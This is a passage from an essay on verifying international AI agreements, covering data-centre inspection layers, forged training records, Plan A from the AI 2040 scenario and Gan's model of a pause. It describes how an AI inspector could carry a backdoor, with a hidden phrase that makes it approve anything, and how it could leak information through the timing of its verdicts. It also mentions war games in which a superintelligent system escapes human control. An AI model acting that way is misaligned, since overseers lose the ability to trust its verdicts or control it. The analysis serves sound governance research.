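| Total for a dummy | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,000 |

The inspectors read only the totals. A real warhead gives a total of about 1,000 at every detector, which they already expected, so they learn nothing about its design. Neutron counts vary by chance, and the amount of variation could reveal how many counts the host had loaded, so the host makes the loaded counts vary in the same way.

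A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the dummy instead, so the host must prepare two sets of detectors and let the inspectors choose which set goes behind which object. If one set suits the dummy, it has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead and giving the wrong totals. The host would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting away with this ten times in a row. A failed test may also reveal part of the real design, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

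The proposed detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. They need no electronics, so neither side can hide a recorder or a switch in them.

Glaser and his co-authors tested the idea only in computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues (2016) then built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, and detected whether two arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes matched. Neutron pictures of this kind may still not reveal a switch between isotopes, such as replacing weapons-grade uranium with uranium that is useless for a bomb. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) addressed this with high-energy photons in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. They could detect the substitution of lead for uranium in a mock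 warhead. Neither experiment used a real warhead, and both methods depend on the reference object being genuine.

### What a state would have to prove about its computers

Suppose two governments agree not to train any large AI model without first testing it for certain dangers. To check this, each needs to know which models the other has trained, and the data and code it used. But that is also the information a rival would most like to steal. The same trade-off between transparency and security made inspections in Iraq difficult.

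*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how inspectors might check AI data centres without exposing secrets. This working paper for the RAND Corporation draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Each government would confidentially declare its large computing clusters and how it used them. Inspectors would then verify that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Each of these goals has two parts.

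| Goal | What inspectors must establish | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are compliant | The state really did what it declared | Invent the records of a harmless training run |
| | What it declared follows the rules | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it skipped a test |
| No undeclared uses exist | Known data centres did nothing else on a large scale | Train a second model on the same chips |
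| | There are no large hidden clusters | Divert chips to a secret site |

A cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. Even a perfect system would show only that a state had obeyed the technical rules. A model that stays below a training limit or passes a test may still be dangerous, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

### Six layers of checking

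Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts of the problem. In one layer, AI chips would run only approved basic software, which would keep a signed record of their work. This could give inspectors the fullest view of what the chips did, but it relies on hardware that the inspected state controls and may have made. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws in existing chips, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

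Some designs would also make chips stop working unless they regularly received confirmation that their owner was complying. These designs would enforce an agreement as well as check compliance, but whoever issued the confirmations could shut down a rival's AI by withholding them. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

A second layer is network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Tapping the links between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced and closely guarded hardware in the industry. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would capture less traffic, and even one of these could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds. No one has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

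The third layer uses sensors that measure electricity use, heat or electromagnetic signals. They are simpler and could be fitted to existing equipment, but they give only indirect evidence of what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The operators in that case were cooperative, and nobody had systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work.

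The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that each state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the other side has secured. Every visit would last equally long, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. These methods need little new technology and could start soon, but they rely on violations involving many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model, not counting staff at Microsoft. If 200 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would fall to 18%. (These percentages are invented.)

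Six layers offer less protection if they share weaknesses. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, fewer than 2% of violations would escape all six. But the network taps and the sensors may depend on the same secure computers to analyse their data, and a small, loyal group of conspirators could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

### Following one training run

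Suppose a state declares that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days (these figures are also invented). The developer saved a snapshot of the model every hour, along with the code and data. During training, it gave the inspectors a hash of each record, which is a short string of characters computed from the record's contents. The hash reveals practically nothing about the record, but any change to the record would produce a different hash. The developer therefore committed to one set of records before it knew which ones the inspectors would check.

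The inspectors then pick 60 of the 2,400 hours at random. For each one, they load the snapshot from the start of the hour into a jointly trusted facility, repeat that hour's training and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. If the developer had falsified 5% of the hours, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

The facility must satisfy both sides, so the inspectors supply, guard and operate the computers to be able to trust the results, while the inspected state controls what leaves the building. To make sure its model stays inside, the state would watch the operators, search them for storage devices when they leave and perhaps surround the room with a metal cage to block radio signals.

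Repeating 60 hours of training on 1,000 trusted chips would take 50 days. In the earlier example of a race for decisive victory, the injured state had as little as three months to respond, so inspectors who started only after the training run ended would be too late. They could check the records every few days instead, and Baker and colleagues estimate that costs would rise roughly in proportion to the speed of checking.

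Even if nobody has cheated, repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same result. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the result slightly. Inspectors must allow for small differences, but not so much that a forger can exploit the allowance. In some experiments, the differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible at low cost for running finished models, as opposed to training them.

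A forger could also join the records of two training runs. Only the hour where the records meet would be false, and a sample of 60 hours would have a 2.5% chance of including it. Inspectors would need a test that uses little enough computing power to run on every hour, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. A forger could also write "training" code that secretly copies a finished model out of the data. To counter this, inspectors could require the developer to use the data in a random order, and check that each snapshot has memorized the data it was trained on most recently. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and somebody may find a forgery that gets past all of them.

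Suppose that the records are genuine. The inspectors still have to ask whether the chips did anything else, so they compare the computing that took place with the computing that the declared run needed. Electricity meters could show how many hours the chips were active. One way to estimate how many of those hours the declared run accounts for is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (a chip's top speed per hour × utilization).

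Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a program uses, which can range from less than 1% to around 90%. Suppose the developer claims its run achieved 40%, when good engineers could have reached 50%. At 50%, the same run would have needed only 16,000 chips, and the other 4,000 could have spent 100 days on something else. But if the inspectors assume 50% and the developer really achieved only 40%, a fifth of its computing will look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors could help the state make its programs more efficient, which would mean giving technology to a rival.

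Inspectors could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern they expect from the declared program. But a cheat might be able to imitate that pattern with fewer chips.

Physically limiting the connections between chips could make some of this unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a finished model and send text to its users, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. This would suit a ban on large training runs, but it would not show whether a permitted model was safe.

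None of these checks would find chips the state had hidden elsewhere. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. One per cent of those would be almost 40,000, about twice as many as in this training run. Inspectors would also have to trace chips made before the agreement, and computing outside data centres would be even harder to track.

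### How long it would take

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until much more research is done. They want researchers to build prototypes and run pilot projects, leading security teams to try to break the results, and manufacturers to produce the designs that survive. Precise accounting might require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every chip. The paper lists only $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one leading family of designs, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work in 2025.

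Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about timing. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think so even though they assume developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their plan would add specialized devices to data centres and build a shared facility that both sides could check. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

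Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. They include meters built into chips to count operations. One design would take up less than 1% of a leading chip's area, but nobody had a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when the study appeared in April 2026, the chips would be common between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that more countries may be making advanced chips by then, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meters.

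The estimates differ partly because they concern different equipment. Meters inside chips spread only as owners replace their chips, while external devices can be added to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one such device in under two years. They also point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, similarly recommends starting with an incomplete system that states could quickly strengthen once they had the political will.

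The legal right to install better equipment later could therefore matter as much as the equipment itself. But a state that expects to pull ahead has a reason to keep the early system weak.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

Fixed tests can check that a model matches its records, but checking compliance with a rule such as "do not train AI to design biological weapons" requires judgement. A human inspector could investigate but would remember any secrets they saw. Some researchers therefore hope to send an AI inspector into a sealed facility and erase its memory once it has given its verdict.

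The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a simpler version with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Secure hardware allowed safety tests on a model without exposing the model or the tests, but everyone involved wanted the pilot to work. Scher and Thiergart see great potential in an AI evaluator that both sides trust, but say that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

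A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand verdicts would amount to only 125 bytes, about enough for one sentence, while a large model can take up terabytes. But even a few verdicts could reveal something valuable if an inspector could freely choose the questions. Ten answers would be enough to find a model's exact score out of about a thousand on some test, by asking whether it scored above 500, then above 750 or 250, and so on. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on what the inspector may ask and how often. They would also have to fix the time of each verdict, or a corrupt inspector could send extra information by choosing when to answer.

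Both sides would also need to trust whoever built the inspector. If State B built the system that inspects State A, A would fear that B had trained it to report false violations on command. If A built it, B would fear a backdoor, such as a hidden phrase in the data that made the inspector approve whatever it saw. Nobody can rule out such backdoors by reading a trained model's weights.

The two states could train the inspector together from agreed code and data, and verify the training by rerunning samples of it, as they would for any other model. This would show that the inspector came from the agreed recipe, but not that the recipe produces an honest inspector. They would also have to trust the computer the inspector ran on. Software that checks itself can hide its own faults, so Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips, which can have up to 100 layers, and scanning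 them under a microscope. *If you can't trust then verify*, which presents a draft scheme by the researcher Cankaya for inspecting data centres, likewise argues that designers must assume distrust from the bottom up.

Each state could instead bring its own inspector into the sealed room. But a dishonest inspector could frame the other state if one inspector's word were enough to establish a violation, or hide a violation by their own state if both inspectors had to agree.

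Repeating the inspection on the same data could show that nobody had tampered with the verdict, but the AI inspector might still have been wrong, and someone would have to look at the evidence to find out. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest steps that begin with requests for clarification and can end with the other side's inspectors reading the code. In a serious dispute, the inspected state might therefore have to reveal the secrets that the AI inspector was supposed to protect.

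The warhead test avoids much of this because it only compares one object with another, using equipment simple enough for both sides to understand. For most rules on AI, there is no reference model that everyone agrees is safe. An approved model also stays in use, so its owner can change it after the inspection, whereas a warhead that passes can go straight to destruction under guard.

### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

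On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper on how the two countries might inspect each other's AI (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the proposals above, interviews and site visits would fit most naturally under oversight, repeating a training run under proof, and secure chips or sensors under infrastructure. The researchers caution that the methods are at different stages of development and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry. They also want the two countries to develop the methods in ways that both can trust, which could reduce the problem of inspections relying on tools built by only one side.

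After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement included no verification or enforcement. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place or what it produced.

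The two governments would first have to decide what they wanted to verify. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, asks governments and companies which claims matter most, because some of the tools its developers are building can check only one kind of claim. An article in War on the Rocks considers a treaty under which each country would announce its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Both might want this if they expected AI development to continue, did not think a small lead would bring lasting dominance, and feared the consequences of an emergency race more than they valued secrecy.

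It is also unclear who would negotiate the technical details for China. Several ministries, the security services and the army have a stake in AI policy, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and produce several overlapping arrangements, including technical exchanges between experts, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

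## The AI 2040 scenario: how long a verified pause would hold

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for how the two governments could limit it. It is a year-by-year story in which a deal between them, called Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

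### A deal in 2029

In the story, AI companies are close to handing AI research over to AI when an American president proposes the deal to China. Neither government trusts the other, so the terms have to protect each even if the other tries to cheat.

Both countries begin by declaring where their advanced AI chips are. Most of the chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can find most of the others through sales records. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of the chips. Each country moves these chips to licensed sites that the other's auditors can visit. Auditors also work at the few factories that make AI chips, to check that new chips go to licensed sites.

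Data centres that train new models publish logs, so anyone can see how companies build and train those models. Each government still regulates its own companies. In the early 2030s the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, and use huge numbers of these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. They start raising it again in 2040, although Plan A would let the pause continue if that work were unfinished.

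The deal's designers don't expect it to last forever. Alexander cites New START and the Iran nuclear deal as reminders that such agreements break down. He adds that a state might build a dangerous AI with its hidden 1.5% of chips in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually make even a few scattered computers dangerous. The two countries therefore have perhaps a decade or two to get what they want from the agreement.

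The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan happens, but he thinks every alternative is worse. He defended the plan in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). *AI 2027* was his team's earlier scenario, about an uncontrolled race.

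### What would hold the deal together

Each country would give something up. The United States would publish the methods that put its companies ahead, and China would accept that it would continue to have fewer chips and less computing power.

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably wouldn't want this deal today, because they believe time is on their side. He expects them to become interested if they conclude they can't catch up, or if AI accidents frighten them. He thinks American leaders take the danger of losing control of AI more seriously, but are more willing to carry on because they are ahead. His team has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the two countries agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent system had escaped human control.

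Countries that comply with a pause can still get closer to superintelligence by building more data centres. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that are a year away from superintelligence when they sign a deal in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, they might need only a month. A failed agreement could therefore lead to a faster and more dangerous race than no agreement.

Under Plan A, if the deal breaks down, each country destroys the data centres that the other has built since signing. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction. One method is to design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the rival country. A cruder method is to build new data centres in third countries, where the rival could seize them without attacking its opponent's home territory. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Kokotajlo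 expects that the staff would wreck the chips during a seizure to keep the rival from getting them.

A cheat could avoid these penalties for as long as its project stayed secret. AI 2040 considers a case in which China runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and concludes that the project would fall behind the open ones because it would have so little computing power. Kokotajlo also points out that anyone who fears that a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to get there in months without a deal. That is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement easier to enforce, since a government that believed a hidden cluster could succeed in two years would have more reason to build one.

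### Pricing the temptation to cheat

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a formal model to examine when two countries would keep to a pause like Plan A's. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research, but each can secretly keep improving its AI. Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do.

| What the country does | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
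|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but this time the payoffs come from explicit assumptions. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to sole strategic control, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which wipes out both values, is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that breaks out successfully gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

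The countries decide how much monitoring to buy before the pause begins. Write m for the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce while a country was cheating, and w for the response window in months. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing, for a payoff of 1.0 each. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Monitoring deters cheating if

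2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2,

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a response window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheat risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, but few governments would find it reassuring. By Gan's formula, cutting the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

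Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Pausing instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 1.5, but monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers it by 27m. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate is more than enough to deter cheating at the start, but less than a third of the rate needed for nine in ten breakouts to fail.

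If the response window is short enough, the monitoring needed for deterrence cancels out everything the countries gain by cooperating. Setting 0.383/w equal to 0.056 puts this critical window at about 6.89 months. With any less time to respond, the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan's follower starts six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. At first it advances mostly by copying the leader, and as it gets closer there is less left to copy. In a simplified version of the model, its own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month, and copying closes a fraction δ of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

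(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

If the follower closes 3.4% of the initial gap each month through its own research and about 13% of the remaining gap by copying, it catches up in 12 months. It would take six months at its initial speed, but copying slows as the gap shrinks.

Companies keep building data centres during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that each doubling speeds up research by about 40%. A follower that starts cheating after a year therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats from the first day. At that speed, the formula gives a catch-up time of about eight months, even though the gap has not changed since the pause began. The full model gives these results.

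| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to its critical length at month 18.9. At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. A fixed inspection standard would also fail during the pause. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would be in time at the start but too late a year later.

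Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Gan's example covers only 36 months, but its equations give a window of about two months at month 48. At that point, both countries would pay for adequate monitoring only if it cost less than a third of what the model assumes.

### What would move the date

The 18.9 months depend heavily on the inputs, and Gan varies them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
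|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 or later |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Countries of equal capability, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
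| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

By month 31.8 of the agreement with cheaper monitoring, a cheater would need more time to catch up than the pause has left. The scheduled restart would come first, so the game no longer applies and the agreement does not fail at that point.

Safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. In the unmodified example, the follower does less than the leader. If the treaty required both to do the same amount and inspectors confirmed that they did, the chance of catastrophe during the pause would fall by about a third. Cooperation would then be worth 2.6, so cheating would be less tempting and each country would pay for more monitoring. The critical window would fall to 5.44 months.

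Equal computing power has the opposite effect. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, such an agreement could start, but by Gan's equations it would last only about five months. Even without equal computing power, the agreement would hold only until month 2.5 if the follower did enough of its own research that copying supplied 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%.

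Each country's prospects in a race also affect how long a pause would hold. If the leader would win 55% of control, the follower gains less from cooperating than the leader does and is more tempted to break out. Better terms for the follower would help, but the leader would have to agree to them. Powell's work on shifting power also suggests that promises of better terms later may not be believable.

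### How well the game fits Plan A

Gan's general result, that growing computing power shortens the time to respond, is much more reliable than any particular date. There is no evidence to support the values used for survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative. Gan does not present month 18.9 as how long a treaty should be expected to last.

The example's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems. Plan A's pause begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Under the model's assumptions, the same computing power produces ten times as much progress at that level, so a gap of the same size would take much less time to close. But Plan A would use tradable limits on computing power to keep economic growth to one doubling a year. If this slowed the growth of computing power, a cheat's speed would also grow more slowly.

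A larger difference is the computing power available to a cheat. Gan's follower secretly resumes research with computing power that keeps doubling. At first, this research is only about as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, close to the share of chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss. But under Plan A, auditors would track new chips from the factory, so a hidden project would have few chips beyond those it hid at the start. If the tracking worked perfectly and nothing else sped up the hidden research, the window would not shrink at all.

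In practice, hidden research would probably speed up anyway, because Plan A requires companies to publish their best methods and a secret project could use them. Publication would also help the follower catch up in the years before the pause. If the two sides were equal, whichever one cheated would lead from the first day, so the response window depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan finds that the agreement could never start at the assumed monitoring cost if a six-month lead were decisive, but would hold until month 22.8 if it took an 18-month lead.

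The model also leaves out compute destruction, which could strengthen deterrence by leaving a country worse off if it is caught cheating. If destruction lowered both countries' payoffs after a detected violation from 1.0 to 0.7, the agreement would hold until about month 23. But if it left the victim of the violation with less than 0.6, the victim would do better to wait while the other side advanced, so the threat of destruction would no longer be believable.

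A similar problem appears when Gan replaces the example's mild risks with those the takeoff model produces when both countries race. Racing from the start of the pause then carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would prefer to stay paused, since joining the race would probably destroy both countries. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader's threat to join it can deter cheating, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. The agreement would therefore hold only between those two points, for about four months.

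Fear of AI makes the parties want an agreement, but it also makes their threats to retaliate against cheating less credible if they can only retaliate by building the same dangerous systems. Destroying compute might then be a better threat than restarting AI development, because it need not create any new AI.

How much a breakout would achieve is also uncertain. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader but still reaches the top-expert level later than the leader, which restarts on schedule and gets there at month 39.6. Gan treats overtaking the leader as a decisive success, but cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance because the follower can use it to disarm the leader before it restarts.

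Every finding in the game is public and true, so inspectors never raise a false alarm and the accused never disputes the evidence. In reality, the United States and Russia argued for years over a single cruise missile. Monitoring in the game also costs only money, and the model omits the danger that inspections will show an enemy where to strike. Coe and Vaynman blame that danger for the rarity of arms control. Adding false alarms or this danger to the model would probably shorten the agreement, while adding repeated renewals might lengthen it.

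Even where the agreement can hold, the countries may not keep it. If each expects the other to advance, both will, and that outcome is as stable as mutual restraint.

### Who would trust the declarations?

Plan A depends on an accurate initial count of chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that smuggling could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. Smugglers have got round US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so the Chinese government may not know where all its chips are. It could honestly say that it had lost track of some, and the United States would have no good reason to believe it. Iraq was in a similar position after it secretly destroyed its weapons and the records of them.

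His advice is either to enforce the export restrictions properly or to repeal them, because a deal depends on each government being able to account for its own chips. This might prevent further losses but would not find the chips already missing. The authors also reply that the count need not be complete, since a project with 1% or 2% of the world's chips could not keep up with the rest. That argument is reasonable as long as progress depends mainly on computing power, but much weaker if somebody discovers a far more efficient way to train AI, which open research might make more likely.

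### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Counting chips would not show whether a new training method was safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A gives each country the power to wreck the other's data centres but no procedure for settling disputes before they use it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

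The essay objects that governments normally sign agreements to narrow this kind of bargaining. A government would want to know how disputes would end before exposing a growing part of its economy to a rival. According to the essay, probably no procedure could satisfy both countries, because either might refuse to give other countries the deciding vote.

Kokotajlo replied beneath the essay that his team had debated how much structure to impose and he would welcome a better design. He maintained that open research and compute destruction would improve on today's situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. But the episode ends well because the leaders make a sensible bargain. If they had failed to agree, the Chinese project would still have been fully visible, but the United States would have had to either tolerate it or destroy data centres worth a large part of both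 economies.

The essay's author answered with a comparison to nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it, but judging whether an AI project has become dangerous may depend on experts who disagree. If leaders can't tell when the threat applies, the threat deters them less, and they have more reason to worry that somebody will carry it out for another purpose.

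### Changing leaders

A new leader might destroy the new data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which Chinese officials refuse the deal because they fear an unstable American president might do this. American officials would worry that if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

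Kokotajlo thinks the enormous cost of destroying compute would make it a last resort. He also expects each year of growth to give both countries more reason to stay in the deal, since a breakdown would set their economies back further. These incentives would restrain most governments most of the time. But a pause from 2035 to 2040 would span at least one American presidential election, and one election was enough to end American participation in the Iran deal. Gan's model can't represent this risk either, because each country keeps the same aims throughout.

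Kokotajlo is more persuasive when he compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments spied on each other, but hundreds of their officials constantly discussed what to do next. He expects a slowdown to need the same continuous cooperation, instead of a treaty that the parties sign and leave to inspectors. If so, the deal would depend on political relationships at least as much as on the devices that monitor chips.

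### Would China want it?

In AI 2040, China's reason for signing depends on its falling behind. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that it will grow. China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and as a rising power it may see no need for such an intrusive agreement. Even if a short lead in AI would be decisive, Chinese leaders might not realize it in time.

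Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine his argument about China. He added that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side losing ground generally does. But both countries would have to agree, and the one gaining ground would have less reason to. The chances of a deal might be better while each government privately fears that it is losing.

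### Whether the technology would be ready

Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. The authors estimate that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. But preparation could take longer. If it began in 2027 and took five years, the equipment would be ready in 2032, too late for a 2029 deal to rely on it from the start but early enough for the 2035 pause.

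Until then, Plan A would have to rely on cruder methods, such as counting chips and stationing people at data centres. Kokotajlo argues that publishing research logs would also help, because companies could not wait for an inspector to leave and then break the rules for a month. The logs would cover only declared chips, though, and would be reliable only if they were hard to falsify.

Some parts of Plan A may be difficult to verify even with mature equipment. The plan would confine AI-driven industrial growth to monitored zones, so that neither country could secretly outgrow the other and gain the power to crush it. This would bring inspectors close to robots with military uses. Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons and other sensitive fields. They also think research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper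 and less threatening to security. Kokotajlo likewise wants companies to develop and test monitoring devices before any negotiation begins.

### Slowing down alone first

Kokotajlo has partly accepted a criticism of the scenario from the writer Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. He tentatively suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and training. He expects that slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones.

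Gan's model gives this some support. A leader that is six months ahead can pause for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it, even without any agreement between them. In the calibration, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with more safety research, reduces that to 29%, and the same pause by both countries reduces it to 27%.

Most of what an agreement adds to acting alone comes in the second and third years of the pause. A joint pause of two years lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 7%, and one of three years to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the chance after a two-year pause is 79%. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops holding before the second year is over.

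## Programs that read each other's code

In Gan's model, a country deters cheating by threatening to restart its own AI programme, which works only while a restart would still come in time. If the response came in the same round as the violation, deterrence would not require a response window or patience. In theory, governments could achieve this by leaving the decision to computer programs that read each other's code before acting.

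Suppose the two states in the weapons cap example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, choose only once. Each submits a program, which reads the other program's code and then either keeps the cap or cheats. The states are in a program equilibrium if neither would gain by submitting a different program.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The simplest such program keeps the cap if the other program's code is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to separate papers by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and described it as an equilibrium between the people who choose the programs.

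If both states submit this program, each gets 3. A state that submits anything else faces a program that cheats, so it gets at most 1. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, State A's decision to cheat doesn't affect what State B does in that round. Here it does, because A can cheat only by submitting different code, and B's program reads that code before choosing its move.

However, the code must match exactly. If A's and B's programmers wrote the same rule with different variable names, the programs would cheat on each other. The states could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but people would have to vet every entry and update the list after every revision.

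Each program could instead run the other and copy what it does, but then A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and so on without end.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

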